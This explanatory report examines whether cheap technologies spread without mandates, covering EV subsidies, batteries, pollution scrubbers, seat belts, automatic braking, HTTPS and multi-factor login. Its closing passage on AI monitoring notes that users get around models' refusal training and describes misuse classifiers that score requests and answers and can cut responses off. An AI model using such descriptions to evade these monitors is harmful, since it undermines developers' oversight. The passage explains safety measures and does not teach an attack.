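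### What happened when the subsidies ended

The US federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for electric cars ended on 30 September 2025. That August, the average electric car cost about $9,000 more than a conventional one, according to Claims Journal (2025), so the full credit covered most of the gap. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Record EV sales in the US as tax credit disappears* estimates that a tax credit helped pay for more than 90% of the electric cars Americans bought in 2025.

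The figures below are estimates by the car-valuation company Kelley Blue Book, published in Automotive Fleet, Kelley Blue Book's *EV Sales Crashed as 2025 Ended* and *The EV Sales Drop May Be Leveling Out*, and Cox Automotive's *EV Sales in the U.S. Continue to Rise* (2026). The sales totals for the third quarter of 2024, the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 are calculated from reported percentage changes.

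| Quarter | Electric share of new US car sales | Electric cars sold |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 8.6% | 338,000 |
| July–September 2025, the last with the credit | 10.5% | 438,000 |
| October–December 2025 | 5.8% | 235,000 |
| January–March 2026 | 5.8% | 216,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 5.8% | 248,000 |
| July–September 2026 | 6.4% | 263,000 |

A rush to beat the deadline, like the one before China's solar cut-off, exaggerates the drop from 10.5% to 5.8%. The share for all of 2025 was 7.8%, close to 8.1% in 2024. A fairer comparison is between the third quarter of 2024, before the final rush, and the third quarter of 2026, a year after it, when the share was about a quarter lower. It might have fallen further if some carmakers hadn't replaced the credit with their own discounts. Hyundai, for example, offered $7,500 off one model in October 2025.

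Weaker regulation could also explain part of the decline. Congress abolished the fines for breaking federal fuel-economy standards, leaving carmakers little reason to obey them. It also revoked California's permission to set its quotas, a decision the state is challenging in court. Buckberg and colleagues doubt that either change had much immediate effect, because they think carmakers were already meeting the fuel-economy standards and would have nearly met the quotas until about 2030.

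They predict that ending the credits for cars and chargers will lower the electric share in 2030 from 48.0% to 39.4%. Both figures now look too high, since even the lower one would require the share to grow sixfold in four years. If sales remain this low, California's quotas would also start to affect sales much sooner than in the model, where removing the quotas barely changes sales while subsidies continue but has a significant effect once they end.

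Germany ended its electric car subsidies in two steps. Companies lost them in September 2023, with plenty of warning, and the electric share of new registrations fell from about 32% in August to 14% in September. Private buyers lost them that December with about a day's notice, which left almost no time to buy early. The annual share then fell from 18.4% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024, a decline of about a quarter, as in the United States.

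German sales recovered in 2025, when the electric share reached 19.1%. The European Union had tightened its emission limit that year, and carmakers had brought out cheaper models. The effects of these two changes are hard to separate, since a carmaker facing fines has a strong reason to offer a cheaper electric car.

China cut its purchase subsidies by more than half in mid-2019. Sales of plug-in vehicles, which include hybrids that drivers can charge, had grown by about 60% in 2018 but fell by 4% in 2019, though the whole Chinese car market was also shrinking. But after China abolished the subsidies at the end of 2022, the plug-in share of new vehicles rose from 26% that year to 32% in 2023 and 41% in 2024. Monthly sales did halve in January 2023, partly because buyers had rushed to beat the deadline and partly because of the Lunar New Year holiday.

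By then, Chinese electric cars could compete with petrol cars on price, so buyers needed subsidies less. But the purchase-tax exemption and production quotas stayed in force, and in 2024 the government began paying people to trade in old cars. China's experience suggests that subsidies can end safely once the price gap has closed, but it doesn't show how sales would have fared without any policy.

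The American used-car market is a better guide to what people buy on price. Kothari (2026), in *Used EVs Hit A Record Share Of Overall Used Car Sales*, reports that Americans bought a record 47,862 used electric cars in September 2026, 21.2% more than a year earlier. That increase is strong because buyers in September 2025 had an extra reason to buy, as a credit of up to $4,000 for used electric cars was about to expire. New electric cars cost $55,842 on average in September 2026, and used ones were much cheaper. But part of that discount comes from earlier subsidies, because many of the first owners had received a tax credit.

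### Batteries for the power grid

A grid battery can make money by charging when electricity is cheap and selling when it is expensive, so the midday glut that reduces solar farms' income is an opportunity for battery owners. Energy Connects' *Costs of Big Batteries Are Tumbling and Can Boost Clean Power* gives BloombergNEF's estimate that electricity from a new battery able to run for four hours cost $78 per megawatt-hour in 2025, averaged over the project's life, down 27% from 2024. Solar and wind power became more expensive in 2025, according to BloombergNEF's *Battery Storage Costs Hit Record Lows* (2026).

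China offers a rare test of what happens when a government removes a mandate. Many Chinese provinces used to require new wind and solar farms to install batteries, but the national government ended the practice in 2025. Demand for storage then grew so quickly in 2026 that some types of cell ran short. BloombergNEF's *Energy Storage Growth Surge Goes Global* (2026) forecasts that the world will add 45% more storage in 2026 than in 2025, led by China and the United States. Some of this demand is subsidized, since American storage projects can still claim a federal tax credit.

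Cheap equipment doesn't guarantee a profit either. In *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*, a Chinese news report on battery prices, 陆 (2026) notes that storage systems in China cost about a third as much as in the United States in 2025. Yet in most Chinese regions, owners charge and discharge their batteries only 150 to 250 times a year, compared with about 350 in the better regions. A battery that runs 200 times a year has to earn 75% more each time than one that runs 350 times to recover the same investment. Some existing plants lose money. Local market rules largely determine how often it pays to run a battery, so the return on the same equipment can vary widely between provinces.

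## Why did pollution controls need laws even as they became cheaper?

Sulphur scrubbers, which clean the exhaust of coal-fired power plants, became cheaper at a rate typical of energy technologies. But power companies bought them in large numbers only where governments limited sulphur pollution, and most of the fall in cost came after those limits. Almost all of a scrubber's benefit goes to people other than the company that buys it, so the law had to create the demand.

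### What a scrubber does for its owner

Coal contains sulphur, which becomes sulphur dioxide when the coal burns. The gas irritates the eyes and lungs, causes acid rain and helps form fine particles that shorten people's lives. In the most common type of scrubber, the exhaust passes through a spray of crushed limestone and water. The limestone reacts with the sulphur dioxide, and added air turns the product into gypsum:

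SO₂ + CaCO₃ + 2H₂O + ½O₂ → CO₂ + CaSO₄·2H₂O

A scrubber uses about 1.6 tons of limestone to remove a ton of sulphur dioxide and leaves 2.7 tons of gypsum. The scrubber's owner can sometimes sell the gypsum for plasterboard but otherwise has to dispose of it. New scrubbers routinely remove at least 95% of the gas.

A scrubber adds about 15% to the cost of building a coal plant, according to an estimate cited in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010). The scrubber's pumps and fans also use electricity that the plant could have sold, typically 1–2% of the plant's output. Everyone downwind benefits from the cleaner air without paying the plant for it. *Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies* (Rubin, Yeh and colleagues, 2004) concludes that there are "few if any private incentives" to install such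 equipment.

Until the 1960s, power companies often built taller chimneys instead of installing scrubbers. A tall chimney is much cheaper, and it protects the plant's neighbours, the people most likely to complain, by spreading the same gas over a larger area.

### Laws came before most of the inventions

Scrubbers were an old technology by the time American power companies adopted them. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) dates the first ones to 1926, at power stations in London. Even there, their use was not entirely voluntary, because the authorities approved Battersea power station on condition that its owner controlled the sulphur. The US government began funding research on air pollution control in 1955, but by 1971 American power plants were operating only three commercial scrubbers.

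Congress ordered national air quality standards in 1970. Over the next decade, the number of companies selling scrubbers in the United States rose from one to 16. Taylor and colleagues also counted US patents for controlling sulphur dioxide, going back to 1887. Inventors filed no more than four a year until the late 1960s, and at least 76 a year after 1970.

Inventors responded to expected laws as well as to actual ones. Patenting began to pick up in 1967, when Congress was considering national standards, and peaked again in 1988, although no new law had passed. Experts told the researchers that the 1988 peak occurred because a failed attempt to tighten the law in 1987 had led companies to expect stricter limits.

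In a statistical test on the full set of patents, laws and the failed bill explained 39% of the variation from year to year, while public research spending explained 4%. The comparison somewhat favors laws because the researchers had to judge how long each one influenced inventors, but the jump from four patents a year to 76 doesn't depend on that judgement. Public research still mattered, since a government-funded test site built in 1972 was key to developing the scrubbers that plants now use around the world.

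It seems unlikely that Congress acted because scrubbers were about to become cheap and popular anyway, which would make this timing misleading. Power companies fought the early rules in court, arguing that the technology was still unproven, and their complaints had some basis. Mineral buildup blocked early scrubbers, sometimes within days, and workers had to clear it with shovels, jackhammers or even dynamite.

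### How much cheaper scrubbers became

Companies solved these problems largely by running scrubbers. They came to understand the chemistry better and replaced general boiler staff with trained chemical operators. Taylor and colleagues examined 88 US power plants that had each run scrubbers for at least 12 years. The cost of operating, maintaining and supervising the scrubbers fell 17% each time the total electricity generated with them doubled.

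Rubin and colleagues found a learning rate of 11% for scrubber construction costs. They compared design studies from different years for the same hypothetical plant, so that changes in plant size or coal quality wouldn't distort the trend. The median learning rate for energy technologies is about 16%, so scrubbers improved at a fairly ordinary rate even though governments had created their market.

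Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, reported that scrubbers became more expensive with experience. The results may differ because the data start at different dates. *Estimating Future Costs of CO2 Capture Systems Using Historical Experience Curves* (Rubin, Yeh and colleagues, 2006) shows that scrubber costs rose during the first years of commercial use and fell only later. The 11% figure leaves out this early rise. A firm that bought only when prices were falling would have had no reason to buy in those first years.

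Construction costs then halved over about two decades. At a learning rate of 11%, halving costs takes six doublings of capacity, a 64-fold increase. It is hard to see who would have bought that many scrubbers without a rule.

### Countries with and without a rule

Countries adopted scrubbers at different times, and Rubin and colleagues found that each country began installing them when its rules became strict enough. Japanese plants installed the first modern systems in the late 1960s. In 1984 Germany required scrubbers on all large coal plants, including existing ones, and German companies fitted them within a few years.

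Nitrogen oxide controls are an even better test of whether low cost is enough. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst, which turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Japan began using it in the 1970s and Germany in the mid-1980s, both under strict limits. American coal plants could have bought equipment that others had already improved, but none installed it until 1993. Popp found in *Exploring Links Between Innovation and Diffusion* that regulation had far more influence than any other factor on whether US coal plants adopted nitrogen oxide controls.

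American companies then installed SCR very quickly to meet new limits. A 2018 New Mexico Environment Department document cites a power industry paper showing that SCR costs doubled or tripled in the years after 2000. The industry had an interest in stressing high costs, but if the figures are even roughly right, adoption rose even as SCR became more expensive.

Few coal plants in India installed scrubbers, a mature technology, while the government repeatedly postponed the deadlines for doing so. According to Tuoi Tre News' *India eases sulphur emission rules for coal power plants, reversing decade-old mandate* (2025), a 2015 mandate required scrubbers at nearly 540 generating units, at a total cost of $30 billion. An analyst quoted by Health Policy Watch counted only 11 of 38 units near Delhi in compliance by July 2025. That month the government exempted about 78% of India's coal plants from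 the mandate.

LatestLY's *Exemption of FGD mandate is a positive for coal-based power plants* (2025) puts the cost of a scrubber at 6–8 million rupees per megawatt, or about $35–46 million for a 500-megawatt unit. Sailo's *India's Government eases sulphur emission rules for coal-fired power plants* (2025) reports that officials expect the exemption to cut the cost of electricity by 0.25–0.30 rupees per kilowatt-hour. For a 500-megawatt unit running 65% of the time, that is a saving of around $8–10 million a year.

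A year later, exempt plants produced about 81% of the sulphur dioxide from coal plants within 300 kilometres of Delhi, according to an analysis described in *Most sulphur dioxide around Delhi comes from coal plants* (Das, 2026). The Indian government argues that the country's coal is low in sulphur, so scrubbers there may prevent less harm than they do elsewhere. That argument bears on whether the mandate was worth its cost, but it gives plant owners no reason to install scrubbers voluntarily.

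### Requiring a device or pricing the pollution

American law regulated sulphur in three quite different ways:

| US rule | What it required | How plants could comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 standard | New plants could emit at most 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu of fuel energy | Low-sulphur coal, cleaned coal or a scrubber |
| 1979 standard | New plants had to remove 70–90% of their sulphur dioxide | In practice, only a scrubber |
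| 1990 permit system | Old and new plants needed a permit for each ton they emitted | Any method, including buying permits |

The 1979 standard came close to requiring a specific device, the scrubber. Because it applied only to new plants, it encouraged companies to keep old, dirty ones running, and they bought fewer scrubbers than the government had expected. The standard also drew research away from ways to wash sulphur out of coal before burning it. Commercial versions removed less than 30% of the sulphur, and patents for such methods fell steeply once that no longer satisfied the law.

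The permit system capped total emissions, at 8.95 million tons a year from 2000, and let companies trade permits. Suppose a permit costs $150. A plant that can avoid a ton of emissions for $100 by burning low-sulphur coal will do so and sell the spare permit. A plant that would have to spend $300 a ton on a scrubber will buy permits instead. Avoiding a ton of emissions is now worth $150 to each company, which can look for the cheapest way to do it.

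Most companies chose low-sulphur coal and installed only a few scrubbers. Permits therefore helped companies find cheap reductions but hurt scrubber manufacturers, who cut back their research. Taylor and colleagues argue that permits did no more for innovation than the older standards, because most of the progress in scrubbers came before 1990.

*Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* presents plant-level data that partly contradict this view. Inventions from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but did little to increase the share of sulphur they removed, while inventions from the permit years did increase it. Both results fit the owners' incentives. Under the 1979 standard, a plant that had to remove 90% of its sulphur gained nothing by removing 95%, but under the permit system it could sell a permit for every extra ton it captured.

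The permit system also depended on enforcement. Companies could choose how to cut emissions, but permits were valuable only because the government penalized companies that polluted without them.

### Catalytic converters

A catalytic converter uses small amounts of precious metals to turn carbon monoxide, unburnt fuel and, in later versions, nitrogen oxides in a car's exhaust into less harmful gases. The 1970 Clean Air Act amendments required carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by about 90% within five years, although no mass-produced car could then do so. This was technology-forcing regulation, which sets a target that existing products can't meet.

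The US government had to delay the full standards, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. Converters became standard in the European Union only in the early 1990s, when its limits required them. Carmakers had been fitting them in the United States for more than 15 years by then. Drivers had little private reason to want a converter, and some Americans removed theirs or ruined them by using leaded petrol, which was cheaper.

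Technology-forcing laws create demand for an invention, but they can't guarantee that it will be ready on time. In 1990 California ordered carmakers to start selling zero-emission cars by 1998, but it had to weaken the rule because they couldn't make such cars at a reasonable price.

### Carbon capture

Carbon capture equipment at a power plant works much like a scrubber. A liquid absorbs carbon dioxide from the exhaust, and heat then releases the gas so the operator can compress it and store it underground. The owner pays for the equipment and loses some of the plant's energy, while the whole world benefits from a more stable climate.

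In 2006 Rubin and colleagues used the history of scrubbers and similar equipment to forecast the cost of carbon capture. They predicted that electricity from plants with capture would become 10–18% cheaper once the world had built 100 gigawatts of them. The decline is modest because much of the cost of such a plant is for equipment already in wide use, according to IEAGHG's *Estimating the future trends in the cost of CO2 capture technologies*.

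Twenty years later, the world is nowhere near 100 gigawatts. Only a handful of coal plants capture carbon dioxide on a commercial scale, including Boundary Dam in Canada, Petra Nova in Texas and a few in China. Boundary Dam and Petra Nova both received government grants and sell their carbon dioxide to oil companies, which inject it into old fields to push out more oil. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, Petra Nova stopped capturing carbon dioxide and did not restart until 2023.

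Many estimates of the cost of capturing carbon dioxide at a coal plant fall between $50 and $100 per tonne, and some are higher. The United States offers a tax credit of up to $85 per tonne stored, so whether a project makes money can depend on the credit. Norway instead began taxing offshore carbon dioxide emissions in 1991, and five years later the operator of the Sleipner gas field started storing carbon dioxide under the seabed.

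Many other capture projects are at natural gas processing plants, which have to remove carbon dioxide anyway to make the gas saleable, so these projects avoid much of the cost of capture. So few coal plants capture carbon dioxide that we can't yet tell how quickly large-scale use would lower the cost for them.

### Cleaner processes that paid for themselves

The best evidence that pollution can fall without laws also comes from coal plants. McNerney and colleagues show that the earliest American plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. By the 1960s the average plant was more than ten times as efficient, so it burned less than a tenth as much coal and polluted far less for each unit of electricity. No law required this, but companies wanted to spend less on fuel. Higher efficiency accounted for more than half of the fall in the cost of coal power between 1902 and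 1970.

The average efficiency of coal plants stayed at about 32–34% for the next 50 years, although the best plants had reached 40% in the 1960s. McNerney and colleagues think owners stopped improving efficiency once further fuel savings no longer justified a more expensive plant. They stopped there even though the coal they still burned harmed other people.

Cheaper low-sulphur coal also reduced pollution. After Congress finished deregulating the railways in 1980, it became cheaper to transport this coal from Wyoming to the Midwest. Some plants switched to it before the permit system began because it had become their cheapest fuel. Falling costs led these companies to adopt a cleaner option without a mandate, but they needed to buy fuel anyway.

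Laws can also lead companies to savings they had overlooked. In the late 1980s, as governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the Canadian manufacturer Northern Telecom spent about $1 million to eliminate a cleaning solvent from its factories and saved about $4 million on solvent and waste disposal. The economist Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict, well-designed environmental rules often have this effect. Studies of his claim have produced mixed results, but the Northern Telecom case suggests that companies may need outside pressure before they look for even profitable improvements.

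## Have safety measures spread without mandates once they were nearly free?

Low cost alone didn't bring seat belts, automatic emergency braking, web encryption or multi-factor login close to universal use. All four cost the adopter little or nothing, and they should be easier to spread than sulphur scrubbers because the adopter usually gets part of the benefit. Governments required seat belts, insurers and a regulator pressed carmakers to install automatic braking, and technology companies pushed websites and users towards encryption and safer logins.

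### Seat belts

Ford sold seat belts as a $9 option on its 1956 models, according to The Henry Ford museum's description of the original brochure, *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*. That is about $110 in today's money and was less than half a percent of the price of a typical new Ford. Buyers had a private reason to pay, since a belt mainly protects the person wearing it, and about one in seven did.

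Ford had expected even fewer orders, but it soon scaled back its safety campaign. Time magazine explained in 1963 that the public had not responded. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) repeats a complaint attributed to Henry Ford II about the executive behind the campaign: "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." Some drivers clearly wanted belts, but if they would have bought a Ford anyway, offering belts did little for Ford's sales.

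In 1959 Volvo began fitting a three-point seat belt, which holds the hips and chest with a single strap, as standard equipment. It also let other carmakers use the design for free. Arbel, who cites Volvo in proposing rewards for AI safety, argues that the company gained from the decision through its reputation for safety. Yet for years most American carmakers didn't make any belt standard, even though they could copy the best available design without paying for a licence.

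Studebaker made seat belts standard equipment in 1963. By then, Time reported, belt sales had tripled in two years to $63 million and were running at double that rate. Time credited safety experts with finally convincing motorists. But six states and the District of Columbia had also made belts mandatory, and 30 more states were considering it, so we can't tell how much sales would have risen through persuasion alone.

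A federal rule required lap and shoulder belts in the front seats of all new cars from 1968. It didn't specify a design, and many carmakers installed two separate belts instead of Volvo's single one, according to AAA Northeast, a motoring club.

The rule required belts in cars but didn't require anyone to wear them, and most Americans refused to, according to The Henry Ford's *Buckling Up*. With belts already installed, wearing one was free and took a few seconds per trip. The benefit was large over a lifetime but almost impossible to notice on any one drive. In 1978 the psychologist Paul Slovic and two colleagues estimated the risk of death at about one in 3.5 million trips. People who never buckled up nearly always arrived safely, so their experience gave them little reason to start.

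The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, tried to solve this with a system that kept many new 1974-model cars from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned NHTSA from requiring it. In 1983 only about 14% of Americans wore belts.

In 1984, New York became the first state to require people to wear seat belts, and most others followed. By 1994, 47 states had some kind of seat belt law and 58% of people wore belts, according to Polson, Werth and Enriquez in *The National Occupant Protection Use Survey*. NHTSA recorded 83.8% in 2011 and 91.6% in 2022. The rate has hardly changed since, and NHTSA's *Occupant Restraint Use in 2025* (2026) puts it at 91.3% for front seats.

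Police campaigns, dashboard reminders and changing habits also contributed to seat belt use. New Hampshire has never required adults to wear seat belts, yet roughly three-quarters of people there do. Residents drive the same cars as other Americans and live next to states that fine people for not wearing a belt, so the state's rate doesn't show how many people would wear one if no state had passed a law.

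In 2022 about 8% of people didn't wear seat belts, but they made up 42% of those killed in passenger vehicles during the day. Unbelted drivers may also take other risks, so belts alone wouldn't have saved all of them. Still, much of the harm can remain even when nine in ten people adopt a safety measure.

### Automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking system uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent crash and brakes if the driver doesn't. In 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market pledged to put it on at least 95% of their new cars and light trucks by 2023, and to include heavier pickups and vans by 2026. NHTSA brokered the deal with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. NHTSA said at the time that the pledge would get the systems into new cars three years sooner than a regulation would.

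NHTSA found that only four of the 20 carmakers that had pledged to make automatic emergency braking nearly universal had made it standard on more than half of their 2017 models. Four had reached the 95% target by 2019 and ten by 2020, but five were still below half, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). By 2022, 15 had reached the target, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022).

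IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) shows that the last five carmakers met the target in 2023. Several moved late and very quickly. In one year, the share of vehicles with autobrake rose from 43% to 96% at Stellantis, from 73% to 98% at General Motors and from 70% to 96% at Porsche. A gradual fall in cost would be unlikely to produce such jumps just before a deadline, so the pledge itself probably mattered.

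The pledge's target applied to each carmaker's total output, so a company could meet it while leaving most of its heavier vehicles without automatic braking. General Motors did this in 2023, when only 6% of its heavier pickups and vans had the feature. Such vehicles are especially dangerous to other people on the road. Stellantis was the last company to meet the 2026 target, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), and it did so by equipping all of its heavier vehicles with automatic braking.

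The performance standard was also low. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so slowing from 25 to 15 mph removes 64% of it. Slowing from 60 to 50 mph removes only 31%, and the pledge didn't require the system to work at that speed. NHTSA's 2024 regulation, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, notes that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph.

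Safety ratings pushed many carmakers beyond the pledge. IIHS introduced a pedestrian test in 2019, later added a night-time version, and in 2024 began testing at higher speeds. Carmakers want IIHS awards because they can advertise them. But ratings don't reach every vehicle either. NHTSA estimated that about 65% of new vehicles met the braking test in its own ratings programme. When the programme covered two earlier technologies, electronic stability control and rear visibility, only about 70% of vehicles had them.

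Congress had ordered a mandatory standard in 2021. NHTSA's regulation requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to stop for pedestrians by day and night. *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2024), a review by Congress's auditor, GAO, puts the estimated cost at $23 per vehicle. NHTSA expected most cars to need only better software and 5% to need an extra radar sensor. It estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen about 24,000 injuries a year. Its totals imply benefits of roughly $400–500 per vehicle.

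Pedestrian braking protects someone other than the buyer, so NHTSA doubted that it would spread through ratings as quickly as ordinary automatic braking. But many new cars can now detect pedestrians, and IIHS credits its own tests for part of this. Its awards gave carmakers something to gain from protecting people who weren't their customers.

Carmakers' main trade group sued over the rule in January 2025, arguing that it would make cars more expensive and annoy drivers without improving safety much. The court put the case on hold that February, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

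NHTSA's tests suggest the standard is demanding. None of the six cars it tested in 2023 passed every test. At every speed tested, a Nissan Pathfinder hit a dummy walking along a dark road. A Toyota Corolla did best, stopping for every pedestrian dummy and for a stationary car at up to 50 mph. But when a car ahead braked hard at 50 mph, the Corolla hit it in three of five runs. If other cars need better sensors to match the Corolla, the $23 estimate is too low. The Corolla is one of the cheaper cars in the group, so price alone doesn't explain why the others did worse.

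In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency says in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that 2025 car models still struggle at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), and points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. That figure shows how well the pledge worked, but it includes systems that fall far short of the new standard.

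### Web encryption

HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, prevents other people on the network from reading or altering what passes between a website and its visitors. To use it, a site needs a certificate, a file that lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. Before 2015, a certificate typically cost between $10 and several hundred dollars a year. The site's owner also had to prove control of the address, install the file and repeat both steps before the certificate expired. Most of the benefit went to visitors, whose passwords and reading habits stayed private.

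Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service backed by Mozilla, Cisco and others, began offering free certificates to the public in December 2015. It also made getting and renewing them automatic. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt responds with a challenge, such as placing a particular file at a particular address on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds the file there, it issues the certificate. The program then installs the certificate, which originally lasted 90 days, and renews it before it expires.

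Automation made Let's Encrypt cheap to run. It served 46 million websites in 2017 on a budget of $2.61 million, or about 6 cents each. By early 2020 it served 192 million on $3.35 million, or less than 2 cents each. Sponsors and donors covered the cost, so website owners received a small private subsidy.

According to Mozilla's data, about 40% of page loads in its Firefox browser were encrypted in late 2015. The share passed half in January 2017 and reached 58% that June and 81% by February 2020. These figures give more weight to popular sites, and Google and Facebook had encrypted their sites before Let's Encrypt existed, so the figures are a poor measure of how many small websites switched.

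Google was also putting pressure on website owners. In 2014 it began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in search results, though it said this affected fewer than 1% of searches. In January 2017 its Chrome browser started to show the words "Not secure" on unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or credit card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the warning to every unencrypted page. Chrome was the most popular browser, so a shop that stayed unencrypted risked losing customers.

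Encryption rose by about ten percentage points between Let's Encrypt's launch and Chrome's first warnings, so low cost and convenience probably helped on their own. But Google had announced the warnings months in advance, which gave site owners a reason to switch early. Hosting companies also made the decision for many owners. In 2016, for example, WordPress.com used Let's Encrypt certificates to turn on encryption for all the sites it hosted, without the owners having to do anything.

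Google's warnings would have been much harder to justify if certificates had still been expensive. Google would have been telling visitors to distrust every small charity and blogger that couldn't afford one, and annoyed users could have changed browsers. Free certificates removed that objection, so the lower cost helped mainly by making it reasonable for Google to insist that sites use them.

Google said in 2025 that the encrypted share of page visits in Chrome had largely stalled at 95–99% since about 2020. It announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users for permission before their first visit to each unencrypted public site. Even a free and automatic measure apparently needs more pressure to reach the last few percent of visits.

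### Multi-factor login

Multi-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code on the owner's phone. Google has offered it free to all account holders since 2011. In 2019 its researchers reported that codes sent by text message blocked all the automated attacks they studied, 96% of bulk phishing attacks (attempts to trick large numbers of people into revealing their passwords), and 76% of targeted attacks.

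Few people turned on multi-factor login. In 2018 a Google engineer said that fewer than 10% of active accounts used it, and Twitter reported 2.3% for the second half of 2020. Businesses with professional IT staff did little better. Microsoft said that 11% of its business accounts used multi-factor login in January 2020, and that more than 99.9% of compromised accounts did not.

The price was already zero, so it can't have been the obstacle. But setting up a second login step takes a few minutes, logging in takes slightly longer, and someone who loses a phone may lose access to the account. As with seat belts, the owner puts up with a small inconvenience repeatedly and rarely notices the benefit, because a blocked attack looks the same as no attack.

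In 2021 Google automatically enrolled more than 150 million accounts in two-step verification instead of leaving the choice to users. It started with people who had already given it a phone number or another way to confirm their identity. It later reported that break-ins among those accounts had fallen by half.

In May 2022, GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, announced that everyone who contributed code would need multi-factor login by the end of 2023. At the time, 16.5% of its active users had it. GitHub notified contributors in groups and gave each group 45 days to turn it on. Those who still had not turned it on after a short grace period lost access to their accounts. About 95% of the contributors notified in 2023 complied.

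The 95% covers only active contributors, who may have cared more about security than other users, so the true increase was probably smaller than the two figures suggest. But neither the price nor the technology changed much in those 20 months. GitHub also had good reason to overrule its users. An attacker who takes over a programmer's account can hide harmful code in software that millions of other people run, and the programmer has little personal reason to guard against that.

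Snowflake, a company that stores business data, let its customers decide for longer whether to use multi-factor login. In 2024 attackers used stolen passwords to enter accounts without it, and investigators notified about 165 organisations that their data might have been exposed. Snowflake then turned on multi-factor login by default for new accounts and began phasing out password-only logins. Its customers had borne most of the earlier risk, but the publicity hurt Snowflake too.

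### Why adoption rates differed

| Measure | Cost to the adopter | Earlier use | Later use | Main source of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts in cars | $9 in 1956 | About 1 in 7 new Fords in 1956 | All new US cars from 1968 | State and federal governments |
| Wearing a seat belt | A few seconds per trip | About 14% of people in 1983 | 58% in 1994, 91% in 2024 | State governments |
| Automatic braking | About $23 per car to meet the stricter standard | Standard on most 2017 models at 4 of 20 carmakers | At least 95% of new cars at all 20 by 2023 | Insurers' institute and regulator |
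| Web encryption | Free from late 2015 | About 40% of page loads in late 2015 | 81% in early 2020 | Browser makers and hosting companies |
| Multi-factor login on GitHub | Free, with some effort | 16.5% of active users in 2022 | About 95% of contributors notified in 2023 | GitHub |

Price explains little of the difference in how widely safety measures were adopted. Multi-factor login was free on both Twitter and GitHub, but 2% of Twitter users had it, compared with 95% of GitHub's contributors. Price mattered more for web encryption, but Let's Encrypt made certificates free and removed most of the setup work at the same time, so we can't separate the two effects.

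The effort required of users explains more of the difference. Drivers and website visitors don't have to do anything to use automatic braking or encryption, and a fairly small number of companies could decide to adopt each on behalf of millions of people. Seat belts and multi-factor login require each person to cooperate repeatedly. Automatic braking reached nearly all new cars in seven years, whereas belt use took about 30 years from the first state law to reach 90%.

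Visible benefits also helped safety measures spread, but someone often had to make them visible. Drivers can't judge a car's braking system in a showroom, so IIHS published ratings. Website visitors couldn't easily tell that a page was unencrypted until Chrome added a warning. Both changes gave companies something to lose by not adopting the technology, even though it protected people no better than before.

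Private gatekeepers therefore explain much of why some cheap measures became widely used. GitHub's rule was a private mandate. No law required it, but programmers who refused lost access to a service that many of them needed for work. Chrome's warnings left website owners freer to refuse, though they risked losing visitors. Insurers have used both methods. IIHS publishes ratings that carmakers can ignore, while many insurers that cover cyberattacks began refusing customers without multi-factor login after heavy losses around 2020.

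Private mandates can be much faster than laws. GitHub's mandate took 20 months from announcement to deadline. Congress ordered the automatic braking standard in 2021, and carmakers may not have to meet it until 2031. But a gatekeeper's customers can't vote it out, and it tends to act when the harm affects its own business. It may also require only what is easy to check. The "Not secure" label depends only on encryption, so criminals can avoid it by getting free certificates for their fraudulent websites.

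Cloud companies, which rent computers to AI developers, could act as gatekeepers too. But the largest ones, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also build AI models or own stakes in companies that do. While GitHub lost very little by locking out a programmer who refused to comply, a cloud company that cut off a major AI developer would lose a lot of revenue and possibly part of the value of its own investment.

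## Are AI monitoring and interpretability tools getting cheaper?

Monitoring AI models for misuse has become much cheaper. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cut the extra computing it needs to screen for dangerous requests from about 24% to roughly 1% in about a year. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, has become cheaper where computers can do the work, but explaining how a model reached a single answer can still take an expert hours. Most of the known savings came from better designs and newer models, so it isn't clear that these tools get cheaper as people make and use more of them.

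### How a misuse classifier works

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users find ways around that training. Some developers therefore add a classifier, a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. It can check the user's request, the main model's answer or both. The classifier can update its score as each batch of tokens (words or parts of words) appears, and the system can stop the answer partway through if the score gets too high.

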